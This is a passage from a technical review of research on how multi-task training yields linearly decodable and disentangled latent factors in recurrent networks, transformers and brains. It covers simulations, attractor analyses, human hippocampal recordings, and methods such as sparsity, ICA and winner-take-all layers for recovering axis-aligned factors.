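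On the held-out-region test, the median r² was 0.96, against 0.97 when the decoder's training data covered all four quadrants.

Even a perfect network could not reach an r² of 1, because the observations are noisy. The average of 20 observations has an error variance of 0.2²/20 = 0.002, while each factor has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. The best possible r² is about 1 − 0.002/0.083 = 0.976. Noise accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the 4% of variance that the decoder missed.

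Vafidis and colleagues also checked the ceiling at earlier times, using networks that reported their accumulated evidence for each task throughout the trial. The best scores came close to the theoretical curve, which starts at 0.52 after one observation. (That figure is for the plain average of the observations. A decoder that shrinks its estimates towards the middle could reach 0.68 after one observation, though shrinking makes almost no difference after 20.)

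The trained networks' representations show little of the bend that exact logits have far from the boundaries. The large number of boundaries may have straightened the representations, or the networks may never have learned logits extreme enough to show the bend.

To vary D, Vafidis and colleagues added more latent factors and drew the boundaries at random. Held-out scores were poor when N was smaller than D and rose once N reached D. In the recurrent networks, the rise was abrupt for small D and more gradual for large D. This is the clearest match between the theory and the simulations. It also suggests that the recurrent networks didn't just pass along factors that were already easy to decode, because then the number of tasks should have made little difference. That was a possible concern because the random network that produced the inputs might not have tangled the factors very much. The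 researchers illustrate the tangling with a plot of three of that network's 40 outputs, which can't show how well a linear decoder would do on all 40.

With more than two factors, the decoder's training data excluded every fourth region of the latent space. If the regions are numbered in binary order, the excluded regions make up one quadrant of two factors, and the training data still includes every combination of the other factors. The scores for large D would then test new combinations of only two factors.

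### LSTMs and a very small GPT-2

The result also held for other architectures. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they store, did best of all when there were many tasks. A transformer based on GPT-2 did very well with just two tasks for two factors, and almost perfectly at larger D whenever N was at least D.

Vafidis and colleagues conclude that transformers are particularly good at separating latent factors, and suggest that this might explain these models' "unique world understanding abilities". Their experiment is weak evidence for that. Their GPT-2 model had one layer of width 64, whereas the smallest GPT-2 that OpenAI released has 12 layers of width 768. It received lists of numbers instead of text and had no positional encoding, which represents the order of a transformer's inputs.

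Without positional encoding, the attention layer treats the 20 observations as an unordered collection, which suits a problem whose best solution is an average. A recurrent network has to learn to keep a running estimate. The transformer's advantage with few tasks may therefore come from how well it suits this particular problem. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* offers some evidence from transformers trained on a different problem, where representations varied from run to run after single-task training but were more alike after multi-task training.

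Vafidis and colleagues also measured the angles between the decoding directions for different factors. In the recurrent networks, the angles approached 90 degrees as the number of tasks grew well beyond D, as one of their corollaries predicts for random tasks. In the transformers, the angles were already close to 90 degrees when N reached D. The researchers attribute the remaining deviations to variation between decoder fits. Networks with more nearly perpendicular directions also had better held-out scores, possibly because training on more tasks improves both. Right angles aren't necessary for a good score, since a perfectly linear code would pass the test at any angle.

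### A two-dimensional memory

The recurrent networks have to store their estimate between pieces of evidence. To find out how, Vafidis and colleagues removed the input from a network trained on 24 tasks and searched for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that don't change over time. The fixed points covered a two-dimensional sheet. Neuroscientists call such a set of stable states a continuous attractor, because the network can settle anywhere on it.

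Position on the sheet corresponded to the two factors. The researchers confirmed that the sheet was two-dimensional by calculating how the network responded to a small push away from each fixed point. Pushes in two directions faded very slowly, while pushes in all other directions faded much faster. The network could therefore hold any combination of the two factors in memory and adjust it as new observations arrived. In a version with a 500-millisecond delay before the answer, the stored estimate drifted only slightly.

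A network trained without noise did not develop this sheet. Vafidis and colleagues then trained networks at higher noise levels and tested all of them at σ = 0.2. More noise in training consistently improved the held-out scores. Networks trained on 3 tasks with more noise did as well as networks trained on 12 tasks with less, although their accuracy during training fell to the low 90s.

More noise makes individual answers less reliable, but it extends the range over which they carry information about distance from a boundary. At σ = 0.4, an estimate 0.25 from a boundary is on the wrong side about once in 385 trials, which is often enough for a network to learn from. At σ = 0.2, this happens about once in 90 million trials.

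If that is the reason, training a network on the distances directly should make up for having few tasks. The networks trained to output their accumulated evidence had targets that provided these distances, at least roughly. These networks outperformed the standard ones when there were few tasks, and the difference shrank as the number of tasks grew.

### Correlated factors and curved boundaries

Real latent factors are rarely independent. For example, ripe fruit may tend to be large, so a network might learn a single "big and ripe" factor. Vafidis and colleagues trained networks on 24 tasks with correlated factors and tested them on factors drawn evenly from the whole latent space. Held-out scores stayed high up to a correlation of 0.97 and dropped sharply only when the correlation was perfect.

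At a correlation of 0.97, if each factor keeps its original spread, the standard deviation is only about 0.05 along the direction in which the two factors differ, compared with 0.41 along the direction in which they rise together. The standard error of the estimate after 20 observations is 0.045, so the network learned a direction in which the signal was barely larger than the noise. At a correlation of 1, the factors don't vary in that direction, so no amount of training could reveal it.

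Changing the noise had just as little effect. Doubling it along one factor left the median r² at 0.96, and correlating it from one observation to the next gave 0.95.

The researchers tested curved boundaries with a task in which the answer depended on whether the product of the two factors exceeded a threshold. This resembles a choice based on expected value, where the factors are the size of a reward and its probability. They used 48 such curves and alternated batches of these tasks with batches of flat-boundary tasks. The held-out r² was 0.94. Since the flat-boundary tasks were already enough to determine the factors, this experiment shows that adding curved tasks does little harm, but not that curved tasks would be enough on their own.

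In all of these simulations, the researchers chose the latent factors, used them to define the tasks and then looked for them in the network. This is a fair test of theorems that make the same assumptions, but it does not show which factors a network would learn from natural data with no predefined factors. Vafidis and colleagues acknowledge that not every problem breaks down into separate factors and that their tasks are fairly different from standard machine-learning benchmarks. They say they know of no disentanglement benchmark that requires a network to gather evidence over time.

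### One cued task at a time

Neuroscientists have more often trained networks on several tasks by giving them a cue for which one to perform. When Vafidis and colleagues did this with two tasks, the network developed a separate line attractor (a one-dimensional set of stable states) for each task instead of a shared map of the factors. This happened even though they had left out the random network that scrambles the inputs.

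The failure occurs because the cue selects only one task per trial. When the task is to decide whether x₁ is greater than x₂, the correct probability depends only on the difference between the two factors, so the network can discard their sum without losing accuracy. On trials with the other cue, it needs the sum and can discard the difference. It never needs both on the same trial, so nothing forces it to represent a point in two dimensions.

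In the single-label version of Johnston and Fusi's experiment, the network also received feedback on just one task per example, yet it did learn the factors. It had no cue indicating which task that would be, so it had to compute answers to every task for every input. Learning the factors depends on how many answers the network must have available at once, and feedback on one of them at a time can be enough.

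Vafidis and colleagues argue that cued training also wastes capacity. They estimate that D factors would require 3^D line attractors for a family of tasks in which each factor counts for, against or not at all. Excluding the task that ignores every factor and counting each boundary only once reduces this to (3^D − 1)/2, which is still 121 for five factors.

But the estimate assumes that every task gets its own attractor, and the researchers tried only two tasks. In *KPFlow* (2025), 20 recurrent networks trained on four tasks reused rings of fixed points and aligned them across similar tasks. Vafidis and colleagues themselves accept that cued networks can be efficient if the solution to one task is part of the solution to another.

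Animals usually do one task at a time, but Vafidis and colleagues suggest that circuits that have learned earlier tasks may keep computing the answers to those tasks in the background, even when the animal doesn't act on them. The brain would then be under the same pressure as a network that answers every task at once. They did not test this hypothesis.

### Recordings from brains

Abstract representations that Bernardi and colleagues found in monkeys partly motivated the simulations, and recordings from people now show something similar. Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, studied neurosurgical patients who had to learn whether to press left or right for each of four images. The correct button occasionally changed for all four images without warning. A patient who understood this rule could make one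 mistake after a change and then get the other three images right straight away.

Patients made the inference in some sessions and not in others. Of the brain areas that Courellis and colleagues recorded, only the hippocampus, which is important for memory, represented several task variables in an abstract format, and it did so only after patients had learned to make the inference. The resulting representations had similar geometry whether patients discovered the rule by trial and error or needed a verbal explanation.

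Courellis (2025), in *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, analyzed 2,694 neurons, including 494 in the hippocampus, from 36 sessions with 17 epilepsy patients. Courellis pooled neurons from different patients and sessions, so the geometry describes a composite population rather than any one person's brain.

In the sessions without inference, patients lacked the abstract representation but still chose the right button most of the time by the end of each block of trials, perhaps by relearning each image separately. Four images and two hidden rules give only eight combinations, few enough to memorise, whereas the theorems concern continuous factors and calibrated probabilities. The study therefore links abstract representations more to solving the task by inference than to performing it well.

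*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* reports that animals can perform a task equally well by memorising or by exploiting its structure, and that the geometry of activity in the prefrontal cortex can reveal which strategy they used. In *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, two monkeys reused a pattern of decision-related activity across several tasks but not in a reversed version of one of them.

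Results differ on whether single neurons respond to one factor or several. In both the recurrent networks and the transformers of Vafidis and colleagues, individual units responded to both latent factors. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, found similar mixing in people who chased virtual prey with a joystick, whose hippocampal neurons responded to combinations of the player's own position, the positions of prey and predator, and gaze direction. By contrast, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026) reports that, among 3,109 neurons from 16 patients, distinct neurons responded to the content of a picture and to the question the patient had to answer about it.

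None of these recordings varied the number of tasks, which was the variable the simulations studied. Johnston and Fusi wrote in 2023 that hardly anyone had recorded from animals that perform more than a couple of distinct tasks. They proposed a direct test in which an animal learns many tasks that depend on three of five features. Its brain should represent those three abstractly and encode the other two in a less orderly form.

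Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, varied the relationship between two tasks instead. The 54 people in their analysis predicted whether a seed would grow. For one kind of seed, growth depended on the amounts of water and sunlight, and for the other, on the seed's horizontal and vertical position on a screen. The rule connecting the two features to the outcome was the same in both tasks for half of the participants, while the other half learned two orthogonal rules. The tasks alternated, and participants could tell from the type of seed which features to use.

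During training, people with the shared rule were right 60% of the time and people with different rules 67%, although the researchers had expected the shared rule to help. In a later test without feedback, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and both groups did equally well on new examples.

Magnetic recordings of brain activity suggest a reason. In the shared-rule group, corresponding stimuli from the two tasks initially produced similar activity. By the test phase they produced dissimilar activity, as they did in the other group. Menghi and colleagues interpret this as the brain gradually separating two tasks it had been confusing.

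The effect also appeared in a small neural network, but it depended on how the inputs encoded the features. When the four features had completely separate input directions, networks with and without a shared rule learned equally fast. When the directions for the two tasks partly overlapped, the networks with a shared rule learned more slowly, as people did. When the two tasks used identical inputs, the networks with a shared rule learned far faster, because they could ignore the cue and treat the two tasks as one.

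This result is consistent with the theorems, which cover what a competent network must represent, not how quickly it learns. The two tasks also depended on different features, and a cue selected one task on each trial, so the experiment resembles cued training more than simultaneous multi-task learning. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that related tasks always help a learner find a common representation.

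The order of training may also matter. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* describes people and networks that learned one task before starting another. When the tasks were similar, both learned the second task faster, but it interfered more with what they had learned from the first. Menghi and colleagues suggest that their own participants may have missed this speedup because their two tasks alternated from the start, so participants had no time to master one before the other began to interfere.

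## Are linearly decodable factors disentangled?

Ripeness r and size s are linearly decodable from a network with one unit for r + s and another for r − s, although neither unit corresponds to ripeness or size alone. The factors are orthogonal but not axis-aligned. Training on many tasks can explain orthogonality, at least in the logits, but explaining axis alignment requires further assumptions about the tasks, the factors or the units.

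### Why many tasks give right angles

Leaving out a constant and an overall scale, the decoder in the trilateration theorem is A = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ. Each row of A lists the weights that recover one factor, so two factors are orthogonal when the dot product of their rows is zero. Vafidis and colleagues collect these dot products in one matrix, known as the Gram matrix:

AAᵀ = (CᵀC)⁻¹CᵀC(CᵀC)⁻¹ = (CᵀC)⁻¹.

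The factors are all orthogonal exactly when CᵀC is diagonal. Its entry for ripeness and size is the sum, over all tasks, of the task's ripeness weight times its size weight. For random tasks, these products are positive as often as negative, so the sum grows only as √N, while the diagonal entries grow as N. The angles between factors therefore approach 90 degrees when N is much larger than D. With two factors, the angle typically differs from 90 degrees by about 8 degrees for 24 random tasks and 4 degrees for 100.

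A practical benefit of orthogonal factors is that the errors in their estimates are uncorrelated if the distances from the task boundaries have independent errors of equal size. The covariance of the estimation errors is then proportional to (CᵀC)⁻¹, which is diagonal when the factors are orthogonal.

A network might learn two tasks about fruit. One depends only on ripeness, so its weights on ripeness and size are (1, 0). The other is whether the fruit is worth buying, with weights (0.707, 0.707). The Gram matrix of the decoding directions has 1 and 3 on its diagonal and −1 elsewhere, so the directions are 125 degrees apart. An error that makes a fruit seem riper therefore also tends to make it seem smaller.

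If we add two tasks, one that depends on size, (0, 1), and one on whether the fruit is large for its ripeness, (−0.707, 0.707), then CᵀC becomes twice the identity matrix, and the directions for ripeness and size are at right angles. The table gives the weights that recover ripeness and size from the four distances, and those for the rotated factors u = (r + s)/√2 and v = (r − s)/√2.

| Factor | Ripe? | Worth buying? | Large? | Large for its ripeness? |
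| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0 | −0.354 |
| s | 0 | 0.354 | 0.5 | 0.354 |
| u | 0.354 | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0 |
| v | 0.354 | 0 | −0.354 | −0.5 |

### The rotation problem

The weights for u and v are also at right angles, and this extends beyond the example. For any rotation Q, a world with factors Qx and task matrix CQᵀ has the same labels as a world with factors x and task matrix C. The rotation changes CᵀC to QCᵀCQᵀ. If the tasks point evenly in all directions, CᵀC is N/D times the identity matrix and rotating it has no effect, so every rotated set of factors is exactly as orthogonal as the original set.

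Vafidis and colleagues give equal singular values of C as a sufficient condition for orthogonality, but under that condition orthogonality can't single out the true factors. They fitted their decoders to known values of x₁ and x₂ and found nearly perpendicular directions. With evenly spread tasks, decoders for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ should have been just as perpendicular.

Uneven tasks favour one set of axes, but not necessarily the true one. If two tasks depend on ripeness (r) and one on size (s), r and s are orthogonal, while u and v are 109 degrees apart. If two tasks depend on u and one on v, then u and v are orthogonal and r and s are not. The favoured axes therefore depend on the tasks, even if the fruit is the same.

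The corollary also covers only the logits. In a hidden layer with D units, the representation could be z = Mx for any invertible matrix M, since the readout W = CM⁻¹ would produce the correct logits. The decoder is then M⁻¹, which doesn't depend on the tasks. For example, if z₁ = r + s and z₂ = s, the decoding directions for ripeness (r) and size (s) are 135 degrees apart regardless of the number of tasks.

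So the right angles between factors in the hidden layers of trained networks need another explanation. One possible explanation is that training favors small readout weights and activations. If the tasks and the factors are both evenly spread, the solution that minimizes the sum of squared readout weights and squared activations keeps the factors at right angles. Minimizing this sum still doesn't determine the rotation.

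### Does it matter which unit carries a factor?

A linear readout with unconstrained weights can work equally well with disentangled factors or any invertible linear mixture of them, because its weights can undo the mixing. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* that a readout fitted by maximum likelihood makes identical predictions from mixed and unmixed factors, even with a limited number of examples, provided the best fit is unique.

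This supports Johnston and Fusi's point that mixed codes can generalise well. Vafidis and colleagues agree, writing that "there is nothing special about individual factors being encoded by individual neurons."

The argument for axis alignment is mainly that it helps people understand a network. Fitting a linear decoder for ripeness requires photographs of fruit with known ripeness. A researcher who doesn't know which factors a network has learned has no such labels, and may have to look at what activates each unit. This reveals very little if every unit responds to a mixture of factors.

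Zhou and Klindt point out a conflict between theory and observation. If factors are guaranteed only up to a linear transformation, we would expect almost all units to mix several factors. Yet researchers have found units that respond to one specific concept in both artificial networks and brains. A well-known example is a neuron in the human medial temporal lobe that responded to Jennifer Aniston.

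If such units reflect real latent factors, separately trained networks should tend to share them. To test this, Zhou and Klindt gave each unit an automated interpretability score and measured its highest correlation with any unit in another network. Among four image networks, more interpretable units had closer counterparts in all twelve comparisons. The pattern was weaker in three small language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. The image-network results are evidence that the units' axes are not an arbitrary rotation, because there would be no reason to expect units to match if they were. They don't show that the shared units correspond to true latent factors, which nobody knows for natural images.

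### Tasks that each use only a few factors

One way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that most tasks ignore most factors. If one task depends on ripeness and another on size, an axis-aligned representation needs only one nonzero readout weight per task, while a representation with u and v needs two.

Lachapelle and colleagues turn this into a training objective. For each task, they fit the best readout that uses no more units than the number of factors the task depends on. They choose the representation for which these restricted readouts predict best. They prove that, with infinitely many tasks, the optimal representation recovers every factor up to order and scale.

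The proof requires the usual condition that the tasks span the latent space. It also requires that, for every factor, the tasks that ignore it together use all the other factors. If the only factors are ripeness and size, some tasks must depend on ripeness alone and others on size alone. With three factors, tasks that each use two can be enough.

The weights must also vary among tasks that use the same factors. Suppose there is a third factor, bruising (b), and every task depends on r + s, s + b or r + b, with equal weights. A representation with one unit for each of these sums would need only one weight per task, so sparsity would not favour the true factors. If the weights vary continuously, no fixed set of mixtures can reduce every task to one weight.

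The factors don't have to be independent. That is a real advantage if ripe fruit tends to be large.

In practice, penalising the number of nonzero weights makes the optimisation intractable, so Lachapelle and colleagues penalise the weights' absolute size instead. They tested this on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, with labels that were noisy weighted sums of a few factors. To score the results, they matched each learned unit with a different true factor and averaged the absolute correlations. This average is 1 for a perfectly axis-aligned representation. Unlike the scores for linear recovery, it is calculated without remixing the units first. With a suitable penalty, the method scored highly even when the factors were strongly correlated.

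However, a suitable penalty is hard to choose. Performance on held-out data can't guide the choice, because an entangled representation can predict just as well as a disentangled one. The method may also need a very large number of tasks. According to Chen and colleagues, the experiments used more than 100,000.

### Independent factors

The distribution of the factors can also reveal their axes. Suppose ripeness r and size s are independent and each is spread evenly between −½ and ½, so the fruit fills a square. Plotted against u and v, the square stands on one corner. When u is at its maximum, v must be zero, so u and v are dependent even though they are uncorrelated. Searching for axes along which the data are independent would therefore recover r and s.

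Linear independent component analysis (ICA) is a standard method for such a search. It can't undo the nonlinear map from ripeness and size to pixels. Locatello and colleagues proved that independence alone isn't enough to recover the factors when the mixing can be nonlinear. But multi-task training can remove the nonlinear part, leaving a linear mixture that ICA can separate.

*Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proves that these two steps recover every factor up to order and scale. The proof assumes that the factors are independent and not normally distributed, that there are D tasks with an invertible task matrix, that the representation has D units, and that training reaches the optimum. Normal distributions are a problem because the joint distribution of independent normal factors with equal variance looks the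 same after any rotation.

Their experiments used 16, 24 or 50 binary factors, and the number of tasks ranged from half the number of factors to the same number. On regression tasks, ICA recovered the individual factors much better than either the untransformed representation or principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated axes. All three versions predicted the labels about equally well, so task performance could not be used to tell which one had separated the factors.

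The gains were smaller in classification. ICA did not help with 50 factors, or with 24 factors and 12 tasks. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to suboptimal classifiers, whose representations may not be linear mixtures of the factors.

They also prove that, under severe assumptions, a single task can be enough if training directly requires the units to be independent and identically distributed. After rescaling by the task's weights, all factors must have the same distribution, and the logarithm of its density must be a polynomial whose degree grows at least in proportion to D. The learner must also search a restricted set of representations that includes the right one. The experiments all used at least D/2 tasks, so they don't test this case.

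ICA depends on the factors being independent, which is often unrealistic. When Lachapelle and colleagues applied it to representations of strongly correlated factors, it recovered the individual factors much less well.

### Factors that are causes in some tasks and effects in others

Normally distributed factors may still be recoverable if their relationship to the target changes between tasks. For example, ripeness is one cause of the target when the task is to predict a fruit's price, but an effect of the target when the task is to predict how long the fruit has been in storage. In the second stage of their method, Chen and colleagues assume that in each task, every factor is either a cause or an effect of the target, and that these roles vary between tasks. A factor unrelated to the target counts as a cause with zero weight.

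Among examples with the same target value, their model treats the causes as independent standard normal variables and each effect as normal, with a mean proportional to the target and a different variance. Such examples may therefore vary little in ripeness in one task and little in size in another. The true factors are uncorrelated in both sets of examples, but u and v are correlated in both, which rules out the rotation.

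Chen and colleagues freeze the representation from the first stage and use maximum likelihood to estimate the linear mixture and each factor's role in each task. They prove that this recovers the factors up to order and scale, provided their means and variances change in enough different ways across tasks and target values.

If two causes add up to a price, then among fruits with the same price, the higher one cause is, the lower the other is. The model leaves out this dependence. This keeps the likelihood easy to calculate, but the theorem assumes that the simplified distribution is the true one.

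The simplification barely reduced accuracy in simulations that included the dependence. With 200 tasks, up to 50 factors and a linear mixture, the mean correlation with the true factors was about 0.99 or higher. When a random neural network mixed 20 factors, the correlation ranged from 0.84 to 0.98. The best linear alignment of the first-stage representation had about the same correlation, so the second stage added almost no error. The second stage also identified every cause and effect correctly.

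On the superconductor data, the mean correlation between individual factors found in repeated runs was 0.99 with 5 units, 0.97 with 10, 0.85 with 20 and 0.46 with 40. Agreement up to a linear transformation fell less, to 0.93 with 20 units and 0.79 with 40. So with more units, the individual factors became unstable while the space they span stayed fairly consistent.

### Winner-take-all layers

Gutheil and colleagues put the constraint on the units. Their network's last hidden layer is divided into several groups of units, called heads. In each head, the most active unit outputs 1 and the others output 0. The latent factors are again categories.

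For example, suppose fruit is red or green and round or long, and the network has two heads with two units each. To tell all four kinds of fruit apart, each head has to split them into two pairs. It can split them by colour, by shape, or by a mixed grouping that puts red round fruit with green long fruit. If either head used the mixed grouping, no linear readout could recover both colour and shape. So if the tasks make both linearly decodable, one head must encode colour and the other shape.

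Gutheil and colleagues prove the general result for any number of factors that each have the same number of categories. The network must have one head per factor and one unit per category, the task matrix must have full rank, and every output must equal the correct probability.

Training such a network is difficult because the winner-take-all step has no useful gradient. Softmax units, a smooth substitute, produced blurry outputs with no clear winner. The researchers therefore kept the hard winner-take-all step, added random noise and used an approximate gradient. They counted the tasks as solved if the average error in the probabilities was below one in a million.

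| Simulation | Tasks | Runs that solved every task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads match the factors | 20 | 3 of 5 |
| Heads match the factors | 25 | 2 of 5 |
| Heads match the factors | 30 | 3 of 5 |
| Heads have spare units | 50 | 4 of 5 |
| Spare units and five irrelevant factors | 50 | 5 of 5 |

Every run that solved all its tasks also separated the factors. But even in the setup that matches the theorem, two or three runs out of five failed to reach the optimum the theorem assumes. These failures are easy to detect because they show up as errors on the tasks.

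No run reached optimal performance with fewer than 20 tasks. The theorem requires 25, one for each category, which is more than necessary. The simulation had five factors with five categories each, and once four categories of a factor are ruled out, the fifth is certain. Each factor therefore has four independent quantities, or 20 in total, so 20 sufficiently different tasks can determine the factors.

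Spare units make training easier, but they also let a head encode information about more than one factor. In the failed run with ten units per head, one head encoded a factor with only three categories, and its extra units carried information about a different factor. The network still recovered 28 of the 30 categories.

The method also worked on images of coloured shapes, where three of five runs separated all four factors perfectly. This experiment included a penalty on the readout weights, similar to the approach of Lachapelle and colleagues. Separation was weaker without the penalty, so the winner-take-all layer was not solely responsible for the result.

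### Non-negative activity with an energy cost

Biological neurons can't fire at negative rates, and ReLU units can't have negative outputs. Zhou and Klindt prove that this restriction, combined with a preference for low activity, can make each unit encode one factor.

Suppose r and s are independent and follow exponential distributions with a mean of 1, so that small values are common and large ones rare. Each then has a variance of 1. Compare three possible units with the same variance:

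| Unit | Mean activity | Mean squared activity | Ever negative? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r | 1 | 2 | No |
| (r + s)/√2 | 1.41 | 3 | No |
| (r − s)/√2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Adding factors together increases energy use because their positive means add up. Subtracting one from the other would reduce it, but non-negative units can't represent the difference. Of the remaining options, encoding one factor per unit uses the least energy.

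The theorem requires exactly as many units as factors. It also holds the total variance of the activity within each class fixed, since otherwise a network could reduce its squared activity by scaling down all its units. The factors must be non-negative, with exponential distributions whose rates differ between classes, and every class must be equally common and have the same entropy. Finally, training must find the representation with the least squared activity among all those with the lowest possible loss.

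In the simulations, every configuration recovered the factors almost perfectly up to a linear transformation. Only networks with both non-negative factors and ReLU outputs became axis-aligned. This happened slowly, but weight decay sped it up. Moderate departures from the exponential distribution or from equal entropy reduced alignment only slightly. When the factors could be negative, alignment became much worse.

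This helps explain why the recurrent networks of Vafidis and colleagues had mixed units even though they used ReLU and only about 10% of the units were active at a time. Their factors ranged from −½ to ½ and they had 64 units for two factors, both of which violate the theorem's assumptions.

### Recovering sparse factors from mixed units

Individual factors may be recoverable even if units still mix them and there are too few units to decode every factor linearly. Suppose two units encode ripeness (r), size (s) and bruising (b) as z₁ = r + 0.7b and z₂ = s + 0.7b. Weighted sums of the two activations cannot recover all three factors. But if at most one factor is nonzero at any time, the activity pattern (0.7, 0.7) must come from bruising, because ripeness and size could produce it only if both were nonzero.

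Zhou and Klindt apply this idea to networks whose labels depend on A\*x, a compressed version of the factors x with fewer dimensions than x. They assume that at most k factors are nonzero at once, and that A\* doesn't map any nonzero vector with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero. Two k-sparse vectors differ in at most 2k entries, so A\* never maps two different ones to the same point. An optimal network with enough units loses exactly the same information as A\*, so it also keeps these vectors distinct.

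In simulations, an ordinary linear decoder recovered only as much of the factors' variance as the number of dimensions allows. A decoder that was given the way the factors were mixed and searched for the sparsest explanation recovered the factors almost perfectly.

Researchers usually don't know a real network's mixture. When Zhou and Klindt had an algorithm learn it from the activations alone, the mean correlation between the recovered and true factors was about 0.86 with one active factor at a time, and considerably lower with more. The theorem guarantees a unique sparse solution when the mixture is known, but it doesn't guarantee that an algorithm can learn the mixture.

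### Do ordinary multi-task networks become axis-aligned?

Ordinary multi-task training has none of the extra constraints, so the theorems give no reason to expect axis alignment from it. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues tested whether axis alignment emerges anyway (*On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, 2021). For each of three standard image datasets with known factors, they created ten regression tasks by feeding the factors into random neural networks. A shared convolutional encoder produced the representation, and each task had its own readout with several nonlinear layers.

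The researchers compared the multi-task networks with single-task and untrained networks on four disentanglement metrics, all of which favour axis alignment. One of them, the mutual information gap, takes the two units that carry the most information about a factor and measures how much more the first carries than the second. The multi-task networks scored higher in nearly every comparison. Their average score was usually more than one standard deviation above that of the best of the ten single-task networks.

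Part of the gain may come from the amount of information in the representation. A network trained on one task can discard factors that the task barely uses, leaving no unit that encodes them well. Another of the four metrics, SAP, scores a continuous factor by the difference between the r² values of the two units that best predict it, and this difference can't exceed the best unit's r². A missing factor therefore lowers the score, whether or not the remaining factors are aligned.

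Another experiment by Maziarka and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained decoders to reconstruct the images from the frozen representations. Reconstructions from multi-task networks were sharp, while those from single-task networks were blurry and resembled those from untrained networks. When the researchers varied one unit at a time, some units in a multi-task network appeared to control position or scale, but the separation was less clean than in models trained specifically for disentanglement.

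Networks with a single readout for all ten tasks had lower scores than networks with separate readouts, but higher scores than single-task networks. The theorems on linear decodability can't explain the difference between shared and separate readouts, because they don't cover readouts with several nonlinear layers.

Maziarka and colleagues also tested whether, conversely, disentangled inputs help a network learn many tasks. They trained the task readouts on the true factors and on the frozen representations of three kinds of autoencoder. Of these, FactorVAE encourages disentanglement most strongly, and the plain autoencoder doesn't encourage it at all. The table gives the prediction errors, so lower is better.

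| Input to the readouts | dSprites | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True factors | 150 | 73 | 109 |
| Plain autoencoder | 80 | 115 | 150 |
| Variational autoencoder | 63 | 132 | 195 |
| FactorVAE | 92 | 118 | 152 |

The true factors gave the best results on two collections and by far the worst on dSprites. Every target was an exact function of the true factors, so no information was missing. The error on dSprites must have been large because that function was hard for the readouts to learn from the factors in their original form. FactorVAE also did slightly worse than the plain autoencoder on all three collections, despite its better disentanglement scores. Maziarka and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

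### Does disentanglement help with generalisation?

Other researchers have also found conflicting results on whether disentanglement is useful. Lachapelle and colleagues list three studies that found benefits and two with negative results, by Locatello and colleagues and by Montero and colleagues (2021). Vafidis and colleagues also cite the Montero paper, *The role of disentanglement in generalisation*, as a dissenting view.

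Gutheil and colleagues have since reported large benefits from their winner-take-all representation. They trained classifiers on a new task using either this representation or the original scrambled inputs, then tested them on unseen combinations of categories. With 100 training examples, the classifier on the winner-take-all representation scored 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The classifier on the scrambled inputs reached only 0.973 with 4,400 examples. When the test examples all contained a pair of categories that never occurred together in training, the scores were 0.987 and 0.917, respectively.

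This comparison shows that undoing the scrambling helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of axis alignment. A linear mixture of the same factors might have done just as well, but Gutheil and colleagues didn't test one. They accept that mixed and axis-aligned codes each have advantages, and suggest that the brain probably uses both. They think the particular strength of axis-aligned codes is that they could supply discrete symbols to a system for logical reasoning.

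Lachapelle and colleagues compared axis-aligned and linearly mixed versions of the same factors in a simulation. They fitted linear regressions that favour either small weights or few nonzero weights. Axis alignment clearly improved performance only when the regression favoured few nonzero weights, each task depended on about 5% of the factors, and training examples were very scarce. This kind of regression can pick out the few relevant units in the axis-aligned code, but the mixed code spreads the same information over many units. With plenty of examples, all the combinations performed about equally well.

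## Can a network solve all its tasks with a disordered representation?

A linear readout works equally well whether the latent factors are separate or linearly mixed. A readout with several nonlinear layers can solve every task perfectly even from a hidden layer in which no factor is linearly decodable.

### A scrambled network that makes no mistakes

Suppose ripeness r and size s are independent standard normal variables, so 0 is average. A hidden layer with two units represents each fruit by rotating the point (r, s) about the origin by a quarter turn for every unit of r² + s². This is a version of the spiral that makes unlabelled photographs ambiguous. The table shows the activations for four fruits of average size.

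| Ripeness | Rotation | z₁ | z₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Quarter turn | 0 | 1 |
| 1.41 | Half turn | −1.41 | 0 |
| 1.73 | Three-quarter turn | 0 | −1.73 |
| 2 | Full turn | 2 | 0 |

The best linear decoder for ripeness explains only 0.8% of its variance, and the same goes for size.

The network can still answer perfectly, because rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the origin. Since z₁² + z₂² equals r² + s², the output layers can calculate how far to rotate the point back to recover (r, s). They then multiply (r, s) by the task matrix C to get the correct logits for every fruit. This works for any number of tasks, so adding more doesn't force the network to undo the rotation in the hidden layer.

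A linear readout would rule out this kind of scrambling in the last hidden layer, but not in earlier layers or in activity that does not affect the readout's output.

Changing the activations reveals the scrambling. In an orderly network with z₁ = r and z₂ = s, adding 0.1 to z₁ raises every fruit's apparent ripeness by 0.1. In the scrambled network, the same change barely affects the first fruit's apparent ripeness but lowers its apparent size by 0.12. For the second fruit in the table, it lowers apparent ripeness by 0.22 and raises apparent size by 0.55. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes more generally how two representations can be equivalent on the observed data and still differ under intervention.

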